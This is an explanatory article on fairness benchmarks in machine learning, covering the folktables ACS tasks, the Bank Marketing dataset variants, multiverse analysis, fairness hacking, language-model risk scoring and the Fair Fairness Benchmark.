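The new tasks use the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The Bureau publishes some of the individual responses, without names, as a Public Use Microdata Sample. The sizes and accuracies below are for 2018. "More common answer" is the accuracy of always predicting the more frequent of the two answers.

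| Task | What the model predicts | People included | Records | Commoner answer | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working at least one hour a week, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
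| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Aged between 18 and 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Employed | Aged between 16 and 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Over 16 and employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

Most of the filters have a stated purpose. The task of predicting whether someone has moved is restricted to young adults to make it harder, since more than 90% of the general population stays at the same address from one year to the next and a model could do very well by always predicting "same address". The filter for ACSPublicCoverage removes people old enough for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, and focuses on people with low incomes. The commuting task uses a cutoff of 20 minutes, which was the median commute in 2018.

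Some of the tasks leave little room to compare methods. On ACSMobility, logistic regression beats the trivial rule by a tenth of a percentage point, and boosted trees by about two points. A fairness-aware method that lowered accuracy there by three points would be less accurate than the trivial rule. Han and colleagues found that the gaps between groups also differ from task to task.

The 3,236,107 records in ACSEmployment are about as many as the whole 2018 file contains, children included, so the age filter probably wasn't in force when Ding and colleagues counted them. If the accuracies come from the same records, they are inflated, because a model can easily learn that children don't have jobs. The task also counts only civilians who were at work as employed, so it labels people in the armed forces and people temporarily away from their jobs "not employed". That could include people on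 parental leave, which matters when comparing men and women.

All five tasks include age, race and sex. Folktables offers each task for the fifty states and Puerto Rico and for every year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. Users can also combine states, change the threshold or define a new task. The 255 datasets are not independent tests, because they all use the same questionnaire. The five tasks also share many people, and a worker in ACSIncome will usually also appear in ACSEmployment and ACSTravelTime.

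### Different states and different years

Ding and colleagues used the state versions of ACSIncome to test whether results from one state hold in others, and often they didn't. LFR reduced the demographic parity difference by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A researcher with data from only one state could therefore draw a confident conclusion about either method that is wrong for another state.

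The team also trained models in one state and tested them in the others. Accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall, and a model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in the training state often failed to satisfy it in others. For example, a lower cut-off for Group 2 might lead to positive predictions for 40% of each group in one state. In a second state, where Group 2 has better-paid jobs, the same cut-off might lead to positive predictions for 55% of Group 2, because it was chosen to correct a difference that existed only in the first state.

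Time mattered less. Models trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy on each later year up to 2018, but their demographic parity differences hardly changed, with or without a fairness-aware method. This result is useful for a lender deciding how often to check a model. But five years is a short period, and these years included no recession or pandemic, so the result gives little evidence of how the model would behave in a crisis.

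Another experiment compared one national model with a separate model for each state. The difference below is the rate of positive predictions for white people minus the rate for Black people, in percentage points.

| Method | National accuracy | National difference | State-by-state accuracy | State-by-state difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness-aware method | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
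| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Threshold adjustment | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Separate models were about one point more accurate whichever method the team used. Threshold adjustment also appears far better than LFR, removing almost all of the difference with a smaller loss of accuracy, but the two methods were not tuned equally. Ding and colleagues tuned the boosted trees on ACSIncome but took LFR's settings from an AIF360 tutorial written for Adult. LFR might have done better with settings chosen for ACSIncome.

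They conjecture that no method will beat threshold adjustment applied to well-tuned boosted trees on these datasets. The argument rests on a theorem that choosing the right cut-offs is optimal if a model's scores capture all the information the data contain about the outcome. André Cruz and Moritz Hardt later trained 11,000 models on the ACS tasks to test whether boosted trees come close enough to this ideal.

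Ding and colleagues also conclude, less securely, that neither more data nor 24 years of social change necessarily reduces racial gaps in true positive rates. The gap between white and Black people was 11.5 points on the rebuilt Adult and 14.8 points on the 2018 ACSIncome, which had about 32 times as many records. But the income threshold was at the 76th percentile in 1994, whereas about 37% of the people in the 2018 ACSIncome were above it, and their own experiment had shown that fairness measures change with the threshold. The figures show that a larger and newer dataset doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, but they can't separate the effects of size, time and threshold.

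### A legal duty in place of consent

Federal law requires people who receive the American Community Survey to answer it. This raises response rates, which helps make the sample representative, but it also means that participation doesn't depend on consent. In the folktables datasheet, Ding and colleagues answer the question on consent by stating that participation is mandatory, and they know of no way for respondents to withdraw their data later. Adult's respondents agreed to take part, so folktables is weaker on consent than the dataset it replaces, though better in most other respects.

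The Census Bureau protects respondents' confidentiality by publishing only a sample of the responses, capping extreme values, and giving locations only as areas with at least 100,000 residents. Ding and colleagues believe that nobody can identify a person directly from their datasets, but they acknowledge the risk of reconstruction attacks, in which someone combines several sources to work out individual records. The risk is probably greatest in ACSTravelTime, which gives each person's home and work areas, along with their occupation, age, race and sex.

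Because people are legally required to answer the survey, it is debatable whether their records should be used for a benchmark. In favour of using them, the Bureau has already published the records for anyone to use, with safeguards that few research teams could match, and comparing algorithms makes no decision about any respondent. On the other side, people who could not refuse to answer have a stronger claim to protection than volunteers, and researchers can't recall the copies if an attack succeeds. These objections are a good reason to keep few copies and only the columns a task needs. They are a weaker reason to avoid the data altogether, since the original files would remain public.

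Licence terms also discourage copying the data. Ding and colleagues released their code under the permissive MIT licence but, citing restrictions on redistribution, they provided scripts rather than data files. IPUMS, the University of Minnesota data service that supplied the 1994 records, allows use of the rebuilt Adult only for replication, and researchers with other purposes must request their own extract. Later projects have been less strict with the ACS data, and some offer ready-made files for download.

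### Are the microdata still available?

The Census Bureau still publishes ACS microdata in much the same form. It released the one-year files for 2024, which cover about one percent of the population, on 4 December 2025 (Census Bureau, *Updates*, 2025). It scheduled the five-year files for 2020 to 2024 for March 2026 (Census Bureau, *Tip Sheet Number 4*, 2026). Its online table-building tool also still offers ACS microdata, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Updates Microdata Access Tool With Geography Grouping* (2026).

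The columns change over time, and the Census Bureau's (2026) documentation for the 2024 files lists changed variables. A researcher running a folktables task on recent data therefore has to check that the 2018 definitions still work.

In 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, restricted "noise infusion", a group of privacy methods that make small random changes to data before publication. In *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) warned that the restrictions could reduce what the Bureau publishes. Where it can't use these methods, the Bureau may have to withhold sensitive figures or merge them into broader categories, and small racial groups would probably lose the most detail. In a September letter, The Census Project (2026) quoted the Bureau as still determining a release date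 for its 2025 one-year estimates while it assessed the new order.

The Census Bureau (2026) later scheduled those estimates for 29 October. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the 2021–2025 estimates in January 2027. Both sets of estimates are tables of totals and averages, so we can't tell from their release dates how much detail on race the 2025 microdata will contain. Researchers can repeat existing experiments with the older files, but a fairness benchmark for later years needs the detail on race.

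### One country, and tasks nobody deploys

Ding and colleagues point out that their data cover only the United States. The 51 state and territory versions differ from one another, but they all use the same census bureau's definition of race. A method that works on all of them might still fail in a country where the important divisions are caste, language or religion.

The tasks also don't correspond to decisions that anyone makes. An employer doesn't need to predict whether an applicant has a job, and no institution decides who gets a short commute. This affects what the fairness measures mean. In lending, a low true positive rate means that good borrowers are missing out on loans. In ACSMobility, it means that the model misses many of the young adults who have not moved, and it's hard to see why they would be entitled to a correct prediction.

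Ding and colleagues offer the datasets for testing methods and reasonably warn against drawing conclusions about inequality from them alone. The labels have an advantage over those in COMPAS because they come from the respondents rather than from police activity. But a method that performs best at predicting commuting times may not perform best on loans. The ACS tasks provide stronger evidence that a method is unstable than that it is ready for use, since a method that fails from one state to the next is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere.

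ACSIncome also keeps the $50,000 threshold, so that researchers can use it in place of Adult. The threshold is less of a problem now because inflation has made the two classes more balanced than they were in 1994. Ding and colleagues provide versions with other cut-offs, but later projects tend to use the default. Researchers also still use Adult, as the count by Nepomuceno and Petrillo showed.

### Uneven data for models trained by several parties

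The division into states has made ACSIncome useful for research on federated learning, in which several parties (called clients) train a model together without sharing their records. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to a server. In the standard procedure, federated averaging, the server combines them in proportion to the size of each dataset:

```
new model = sum over clients k of  (n_k / n) × (model from client k)
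```

Here n_k is the number of records held by client k and n is the total, so large clients have the most influence. The combined model can look fair on average while treating a group badly at particular clients. In *FeDa4Fair*, Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2026) call this an "illusion of fairness". They built a library that creates test data for this problem and used it to make twelve ready-made datasets, four from the 2018 ACSIncome data, four from a Dutch census and four from photographs of celebrities.

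The datasets represent two kinds of conflict between clients. Clients may differ in the attribute on which they are most unequal, sex for some and race for others. Or they may all be unequal by race but disadvantage different racial groups. Real states don't always differ enough for a demanding test, so Heilmann and colleagues exaggerate the differences by deleting low-income records from selected groups. If a state has 100 men, 40 of them high earners, deleting 20 low earners raises the men's share of high earners from 40% to 50% and widens the gap with women. The library can also relabel low earners as high earners. In the first ACS dataset, they deleted records until every state had a difference above 0.09. Sex was then the larger problem in 22 of the 51 clients and race in 29.

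They compared the models each state trained alone with three federated ones: plain averaging, an in-training method called PUFFLE, and a pre-processing method that reweights the records. They set both fairness-aware methods to reduce differences by sex. For most states, plain averaging was less fair on both sex and race than the state's own model. The two fairness-aware methods reduced the difference by sex for every state, but in most states they left a larger difference by race than the state's own model. A state whose main problem was race could therefore be worse off for taking part. The fairness-aware methods still produced smaller racial differences than plain averaging, so they were preferable for a state that was going to join anyway.

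Heilmann and colleagues also report that federated training did the most harm to Alaska Natives, American Indians and people in the "Others" category. This may be right, but small groups produce extreme values by chance. When the team split Wyoming into five clients to illustrate the library, the racial difference in the true labels reached its maximum of 1.00 in two of them. A value that high usually means a group has only a few members, all with the same label. If a measure is based on the worst-off group, that group will often be the smallest one, even if the model treats everyone alike. Repeating the splits would show how much of the pattern is noise.

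Heilmann and colleagues warn that, with records deleted, the data no longer represent the states and should be used only for developing and testing methods. The results therefore show that current methods can fail when clients' problems conflict, but not how often they would fail among real hospitals or banks.

### Questions for language models

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced folktexts, a package that converts the survey records in all five ACS tasks into text questions for language models. It writes each value in a record as a short sentence, such as one giving the person's age, then adds a multiple-choice question based on the census questionnaire. The model's score is the probability it assigns to one of the two answers divided by the total it assigns to both. Models often give more probability to whichever answer comes first,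 so the package presents the answers in both orders and averages the scores. In a second format, it prompts the model to state a probability as a number.

Here two people with identical records can have different incomes, so a good model must express uncertainty, whereas most tests of language models have questions with one right answer. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 earn more than $50,000, and likewise for other scores. Cruz and colleagues measure calibration error by sorting the scores into ten bins and averaging the gap between each bin's mean score and its actual share of high earners, weighted by the number of people in the bin. They measure ranking ability by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner.

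They tested 17 language models on 160,000 records from ACSIncome without any training on the task. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and XGBoost, a version of boosted trees, on 1.5 million other records. These are some of the results:

| Model | AUC, multiple choice | Calibration error, multiple choice | Accuracy, multiple choice | Calibration error, stated number | Accuracy, stated number |
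|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 74% | 0.05 | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 76% | 0.11 | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.25 | 67% |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 74% | – | – |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | 82% | – | – |

The larger language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but their probabilities were poor. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, generally made the multiple-choice scores overconfident. Two small instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma family predicted that everybody earned more than $50,000 and were right 37% of the time. Asking the models for a number instead improved calibration for most instruction-tuned models but slightly worsened their ranking.

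Calibration can also differ between groups. In the two worst cases, instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, Black people received scores 0.17 and 0.13 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. With a cut-off of 0.5, a gap of 0.17 would mean rejecting a Black applicant who scored 0.33 and accepting an Asian applicant who was equally likely to be a high earner. The other models had smaller gaps, and a few without instruction tuning erred in the opposite direction, so an audit of one language model reveals little about others.

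These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *Updates*, the release notes from the socialfoundations research group that maintains folktexts, reports that the package now covers newer models such as Qwen3 and lets models reason in writing before they answer. But its latest figures compare two programs for running the same models, not the models themselves. The two programs gave nearly the same results in 36 of 38 comparisons. In one of the others, a small Qwen3 model produced only three distinct scores for everybody in the test when run with the older program, compared with 425 with the newer one. An evaluator could easily have blamed the model for this software fault. The AUC was 0.19 higher with the newer program, but the calibration error was also 0.265 higher.

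Researchers have also used the tasks in larger studies. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) includes all five among its datasets. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, covers 50 language models, six prediction tasks and four ways of wording the prompt. It examines the concern that if many institutions use similar models, they will all reject the same people. The models tended to resemble one another, but they rarely all rejected the same person. A single model's predictions also varied with the prompt.

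## Bank Marketing: one dataset name, several different datasets

Bank Marketing records telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits. It lists each customer's age, job and marital status, details of the call, and economic conditions at the time. The task is to predict whether the customer took out a deposit. Bank Marketing is the fifth most popular dataset in fairness research, but Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) found in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* that papers often use different data under that name.

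They started from the papers that Fabris and colleagues had collected and kept those that sort people into classes using tabular data. That left 142 papers, published between 2014 and June 2021, and 36 datasets. They counted each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment, for a total of 280. With two research assistants, they recorded each experiment's file, target, sensitive attributes and input columns, as far as they could find them in the paper, its appendices or its code.

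### Seven versions in nine papers

The original source offers four Bank Marketing files, and the nine papers that Simson and colleagues examined in detail used two of them, bank-full and bank-additional-full. The second has extra columns and slightly fewer records. Most of the papers treated age as the sensitive attribute, but some chose job or marital status, and one chose both age and job.

The papers that used age also differed in how they divided it, splitting at 25, splitting at 35, or separating people aged 25 to 59 from everyone else. A 30-year-old is in the older group under the first rule and the younger group under the second. Under the third, a 70-year-old is in the same group as a 20-year-old.

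Together, these choices produced seven versions of the dataset. The true number is probably higher, because Simson and colleagues ignored differences in the other input columns. They also assumed that one paper, which didn't explain how it divided the ages, used the most common rule.

### Ranking 13 models on each version

To see whether the version matters, Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each one. Twelve were standard configurations from AutoGluon, a package that builds many types of model automatically, and the other was a logistic regression. None was a fairness-aware method. They used ten splits and measured each model's equalized odds difference and F1 score. The F1 score combines precision, the share of predicted buyers who bought, with recall, the share of buyers the model identified.

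They then ranked the models within each version and compared the rankings between versions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

```
ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))
```

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1. Averaged over all 21 pairs of the seven versions, the correlation was 0.747 for F1 score and 0.04 for equalized odds difference, so the fairness ranking on one version barely predicted the ranking on another. In one run, the second-fairest model on one version was the second least fair on another.

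Simson and colleagues also published correlations for other measures, and repeated the experiment with a set of mainly fairness-aware methods from an earlier comparison. Averaging the 21 correlations in each case gives:

| Models | Measure | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 ordinary models | F1 score | 0.75 |
| 13 ordinary models | Balanced accuracy | 0.65 |
| 13 ordinary models | Demographic parity difference | 0.23 |
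| 13 ordinary models | Equalized odds difference | 0.04 |
| Mainly fairness-aware methods | Accuracy | 0.92 |
| Mainly fairness-aware methods | Ratio of positive prediction rates | 0.25 |

The value in the last row is more relevant for comparing fairness-aware methods than the well-known 0.04. It is still low, and the correlations for individual pairs of versions ranged from −0.13 to 0.76.

### How much of the 0.04 is noise?

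A correlation near zero could mean that different models really are fairest on different versions, or that the fairness rankings are so unstable that even two rankings from the same version would disagree. Comparing rankings from different splits of one version would show which. Simson and colleagues had ten splits of every version but don't report this comparison.

It matters a great deal, because noise pulls correlations towards zero. If rankings are equally reliable in both versions, then roughly

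```
observed correlation = true correlation × reliability
```

where reliability is the correlation between two repeated rankings of the same version. (The formula assumes independent errors and is only approximate for ranks.) With a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.04 implies a true one of 0.05, so the versions really do disagree. With a reliability of 0.05, the true correlation could be 0.8, and the versions would largely agree once the noise was removed.

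There is good reason to suspect that the ranking is very noisy. The formula in the paper's appendix includes only the gap in true positive rates (the equal opportunity difference), so the score depends only on customers who bought a deposit. As with the high earners in Adult, if a group has only 50 such people in the test set, its true positive rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The fairest and least fair of the 13 models differed by only ten points on average. The ranking is less noisy than this suggests, because all the models face the same test customers and the researchers averaged over ten splits. But the splits reuse the same records, so averaging over them reduces the noise less than averaging over ten new samples would.

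F1 scores are easier to rank because they draw on every buyer in the test set and because the best and worst models differed by 20 points. Simson and colleagues attribute the better agreement on demographic parity to sample size, since demographic parity uses everyone in the test set, while a true positive rate uses only the buyers.

Some of the disagreement also comes from comparing different sensitive attributes, rather than from noise or careless data preparation. The model with the smallest gap between age groups need not have the smallest gap between married and unmarried customers. A better test would keep the sensitive attribute fixed and change only the file or the age cut-off. Two pairs of versions in the published correlations probably come close to this. In each pair, the models ranked identically on balanced accuracy, which suggests that the models were the same and only the grouping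 of customers changed. Their rankings on demographic parity had correlations of 0.54 and 0.86, well above the mean of 0.23, although the versions may have shared test customers and therefore some of the same noise.

The 0.04 is therefore weak evidence about how much an unreported age cut-off distorts results. The cause matters less to someone reading a single paper. A fairness ranking on one version of Bank Marketing may not hold on another, whether because the versions differ or because the ranking was never stable.

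### Racial groups left out of COMPAS

Simson and colleagues found a similar variety in COMPAS, where the race column has six categories. They looked at how 69 papers handled it:

| Treatment of race | Papers |
|---|---|
| Kept only Black and white defendants | 35 |
| Dropped other combinations of groups | 3 |
| Merged everyone who was not white | 13 |
| Merged everyone who was not Black | 5 |
| Merged some groups, leaving three or four | 2 |
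| Kept all six groups | 1 |
| Did not explain | 10 |

Thirty-eight papers dropped groups, 20 merged them, and one kept them all. Only that last paper kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. Most papers dropped Hispanic defendants, while 13 counted them with Black defendants and five counted them with white defendants.

The limits of the methods are one reason researchers drop or merge groups, and Simson and colleagues suspect that benchmarking is another, because two groups are easier to compare. Results for very small groups are also unreliable. They acknowledge that there is no easy way around this, and call for fairness measures that show how uncertain each result is. The intervals would often be too wide to be informative, but readers would at least know that nobody has shown the method to be fair to that group. Researchers can also keep small groups in the training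 data even when they cannot draw conclusions about them from the test data.

### Choices that papers don't report

Readers could allow for these differences if papers described them, but many don't. In 98 of the 262 experiments with a prediction task, readers can't tell which input columns the researchers used, and in another 34 they have to guess, so the columns are unclear in about half. Readers can't identify the target in 41 experiments or the sensitive attributes in 23.

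Readers could have answered most of these questions from the experiments' code. Simson and colleagues searched each paper and then the web, but found code for only 108 of the 280 experiments (39%). They didn't count code that implemented a new method without reproducing the paper's experiments. They don't report running the code, so the share of experiments that someone could repeat today may be lower.

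These papers date from before the NeurIPS checklist could have had much effect, and documentation may have improved since. A smaller check of papers from two conferences in 2023 covered the choice of datasets and sensitive attributes but not the quality of documentation. Eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same as before. The main newcomer was folktables, which was used 10 times, compared with 13 for Adult.

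### Attributes that nobody tests

Even a well-documented benchmark can test for unfairness only on attributes its datasets contain. Simson and colleagues listed the characteristics protected by human rights charters from several continents and by American and European rules on lending and hiring. They checked which of these characteristics appeared in the 36 datasets and in the 233 experiments where they could tell, or reasonably guess, which attributes the researchers had used.

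Race was in 17 datasets, and researchers used it in 167 experiments. Age was in 21 datasets, but researchers used it in only 33 experiments. Three datasets had information on disability, which no experiment used, and no dataset had information on religion. The papers from 2023 included isolated experiments on disability, sexual orientation and property, but none on religion.

Privacy law explains part of this. The European Union's data protection law restricts the use of data on religion and health, and American law limits the questions that employers can ask about disability. Censuses often don't record religion, and neither do the mortgage records that American lenders must collect to help detect discrimination. Disability covers many conditions that can change over time, so a yes-or-no column may misrepresent people.

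Researchers neglect even attributes they already have, and the law doesn't explain why. Several datasets describe people's wealth or social position, but researchers usually treat these as inputs or, as in Adult, as the outcome to predict. Simson and colleagues suggest that many people see poverty as a matter of individual merit, and so find it a less obvious basis for unfair treatment.

Geography adds to the problem. *Unveiling the blindspots* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024), an extended abstract based on the same data, reports that 21 of the datasets come from North America, five from Europe, two from Asia and two from South America. Race and religion often overlap, but race is an unreliable substitute for religion in American data because the US government classifies people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. A benchmark that uses American racial categories could therefore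 miss discrimination against many Muslims entirely.

New data is the only real remedy for missing attributes, and Simson and colleagues propose campaigns in which people donate their data with meaningful consent. Researchers can act sooner on the choices they make with existing data.

### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the decisions they must make and the reasonable options for each, then run every combination and report all the results. Each combination is called a universe, so two Bank Marketing files and three ways of dividing age would give six universes. Psychologists introduced the method in 2016, after many published findings in their field had failed to replicate.

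Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted the method to fairness and applied it to ACSPublicCoverage, the folktables task of predicting who has public health insurance. They varied nine modelling decisions, including whether to use race and sex as inputs, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to group ages and incomes, and where to set the cut-off. This gave 61,440 combinations, or universes. The equalized odds difference between racial groups covered its full range, from 0 to 1, and its correlation with F1 score was only 0.15, so many models with similar performance had very different fairness scores.

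To find out which decisions mattered, they used functional ANOVA, which divides the variation in a score among the decisions and their combinations. How to stratify the split, meaning which characteristics to balance between the training and test parts, accounted for 37.5% of the variation, more than any other decision. Its combination with the cut-off accounted for another 31%.

Simson and colleagues call this result surprising, and some of it may be due to chance. They measured the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups. The smallest group made up only about 0.01% of the training data, so a handful of people can determine the score. Each way of stratifying also produces a different test set, so the choice may seem important partly because of who happened to be in each one. Simson and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with five seeds, but chance differences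 between test sets would make the choice seem important with every seed. The result would be more convincing if the same option came out worst each time.

### Fairness hacking

In the second half of the study, Simson and colleagues changed only how they evaluated the finished models. They grouped race in two ways (all groups separately, or the majority against everyone else), either kept or excluded small groups in the test data, and used seven test populations, such as everyone, only US citizens or only San Francisco. Together, these choices gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.5% of the models, the equalized odds difference varied by at least 0.9. A model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when they kept all the groups and the whole test set, but a perfect 0 under another evaluation.

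A company could report only the 0, and every number in its report would be correct. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, use the title term for two related practices. One is to keep a single fairness measure but choose which attributes to test or report. More tests make a false alarm more likely, and with 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. In their simulation of 100 people with 1,000 random attributes, some attributes showed large gaps even though the model was equally accurate for everyone.

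The usual protection when running many tests is to widen the confidence intervals, but this can help someone hide a real gap. On a real medical care dataset, Meding and Hagendorff found an equal opportunity difference of 12.1 percentage points by race, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for testing all 134 yes-or-no attributes, the interval included zero. A company that wanted its model to look fair could therefore test irrelevant attributes until the gap by race was no longer significant. To prevent this, researchers must decide which attributes to test before they see the results, and Meding and Hagendorff recommend registering the plan publicly.

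The other practice is to calculate many fairness measures and report the most convenient one. On the same medical data, eight of twelve measures indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against white people. More data wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the measures define fairness differently. Researchers therefore need to justify their choice of measure in advance.

A multiverse analysis makes selective reporting easier to spot. If the company had to publish all 28 scores, readers could see that the 0 was unusual. A dishonest company could also use the analysis to find the evaluation that gives it the best score, which Simson and colleagues warn against. Some evaluations in their range are hard to defend. They strongly discourage excluding small groups, for example, but included it because it is common in published work. Reasonable evaluators would therefore probably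 disagree by less than 0.9.

### What it costs

Adding a decision with four options quadruples the number of universes. A benchmark comparing 20 methods would have to tune and run each method in every universe. Changing only the evaluation takes much less computation, because the 28 scores require no new training.

Sampling can also reduce the amount of computation. Simson and colleagues repeated their analysis on random samples of 1% of the universes, about 614 each time. The importance scores had a mean correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set, but the rank correlation was only 0.53. A small sample was enough to identify the few decisions that mattered most, but not to rank the others.

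Functional ANOVA, the technique used to measure importance, can rank decisions wrongly. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) show this in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* with an artificial example of three yes-or-no decisions. Changing either of the first two always moved accuracy by five percentage points, but the direction depended on the other one. Changing the third always moved it by four points. Functional ANOVA wrongly ranked the third decision highest because it relies on a model that predicts the results, and that model missed part of the interaction between the first two. Their alternative, DECIDE, directly compares universes that differ in only one decision. On two well-known psychology examples, it was only slightly more stable than functional ANOVA when they removed decisions one at a time. They did not reanalyse the health insurance data, so it is unclear whether the ranking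 there would change.

No technique can measure the effect of a decision that the researcher left out. Simson (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, notes that the possible decisions are nearly endless, so someone has to judge which to include. *Lazy Data Practices* recorded seven versions of Bank Marketing, but a multiverse that also varied the input columns would have many more.

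In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) apply the method to 900 ways of predicting long-term unemployment in Germany and say that machine learning researchers have been slow to adopt it. *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by Using Participatory Input* proposes keeping the number of universes manageable by asking the public which options are acceptable. Simson reports that people without technical training generally chose options that led to fair and accurate models, and that their input was especially good at preventing the exclusion of small groups.

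## The Fair Fairness Benchmark: many methods in one shared pipeline

A shared pipeline fixes the decisions about the data that a multiverse analysis varies. One team prepares the datasets, chooses the splits and the measures, and runs every method under the same conditions, so differences in the results should come from the methods.

### An early open comparison

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues built an early shared pipeline, which they described in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018) and presented at a conference in 2019. Developers of fairness-aware methods had often mixed a method's code with code for preparing one particular dataset, which made the method hard to try on other data. Friedler and colleagues separated the two and published the code, the prepared data and the results. According to the project's PyPI page, *Fairness-aware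 machine learning*, one command runs all the benchmarks.

The datasets were Adult, German Credit, two versions of the COMPAS data (one for any new arrest, one for violent crime) and Ricci, which comes from a US Supreme Court case about promoting firefighters. Ricci has only 118 people, so a test set with one third of them contains about 39. It is also an odd prediction task, because the original decision depended entirely on whether a candidate scored at least 70 on a combined exam.

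The comparison on these datasets covered four ordinary algorithms and four fairness-aware methods, which were chosen partly because their code was available. One of the fairness-aware methods was a pre-processing method that adjusts each column until its values have the same distribution in every group, and the other three were in-training methods. Each ran on ten random splits.

No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. The fairness of a single method also changed considerably from split to split, which Friedler and colleagues believed they were the first to point out. One in-training method seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and fairness by sex on Adult, but its fairness varied so much that they doubted whether it was the best choice. They recommended reporting results over a moderate number of splits and for more than one way of preparing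 the data.

They also found that many fairness measures rise and fall together, and advised researchers to introduce a new one only if it behaves fundamentally differently from existing ones. That advice is sensible, but some of the agreement may come from how they defined the measures. One of their formulas averages the groups' true positive rates instead of comparing them. Rates of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.7 and 0.7, so this version measures accuracy rather than fairness, and may well move with other accuracy measures.

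### Five accuracies for one dataset

Han and colleagues built the Fair Fairness Benchmark for in-training methods only, leaving out post-processing, which Ding and colleagues had expected to perform best. To show why the field needed the benchmark, Han and colleagues collected the accuracies that five papers from 2013 to 2018 had reported on Adult. These ranged from about 0.68 to 0.85. On German Credit, three of the papers reported accuracies between 0.69 and 0.78.

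Han and colleagues blame the difference between the papers' results on inconsistent data preparation and splits. These probably explain part of it, but the papers also tested different methods. About 75% of the people in the benchmark's version of Adult have low incomes, so a rule that predicts a low income for everyone would be 75% accurate and would satisfy demographic parity perfectly. Two of the five papers reported accuracies of 0.70 or less, so their methods gave up more accuracy than demographic parity requires, however the data was prepared. Testing the methods in a shared pipeline can separate the effects of the methods from those of the preparation and splits, which isn't possible from the published figures.

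To prepare the data, Han and colleagues put the numerical columns on a common scale and turn each category into a yes-or-no column, which expands Adult's 12 input columns to 101. They split the data with a recorded seed. All methods use the same base model, which is a small neural network with two layers of 256 units for tables and a larger image network for photographs. The benchmark has ten tabular datasets, including the five ACS tasks, and four tasks based on photographs. Another experiment uses Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people have marked as toxic or not.

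Results from a shared pipeline are comparable only with other results from the same pipeline. Han and colleagues' version of the Adult dataset has 45,222 people. Friedler and colleagues used only the original training set and dropped incomplete records, which left 30,162. Han and colleagues' ACS income data has 195,665 records, compared with 1,664,500 in the national data, so it probably covers a single large state, and Ding and colleagues had found that methods perform differently from state to state.

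### Gap penalties, dependence penalties and adversaries

Most of the benchmark's methods add a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

```
objective = prediction error + λ × penalty
```

They differ in the penalty. The simplest is the gap penalty the lender used earlier, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores. It uses scores because approvals are all-or-nothing, so a tiny change in the model usually changes none of them and gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow, while the average score changes smoothly. Han and colleagues include versions for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

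Equal averages don't guarantee equal treatment, though. Suppose half of Group 1 scores 0.8 and the other half 0.1, while everyone in Group 2 scores 0.45. Both averages are 0.45, so the penalty is zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves half of Group 1 and nobody in Group 2.

A dependence penalty is designed to catch such cases. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, compares people in pairs and checks whether members of the same group have more similar scores than members of different groups. The similarity of two scores a and b might be exp(−5(a − b)²), which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards zero as they move apart. With two groups, HSIC is proportional to

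```
  average similarity within Group 1
+ average similarity within Group 2
− 2 × average similarity between the groups
```

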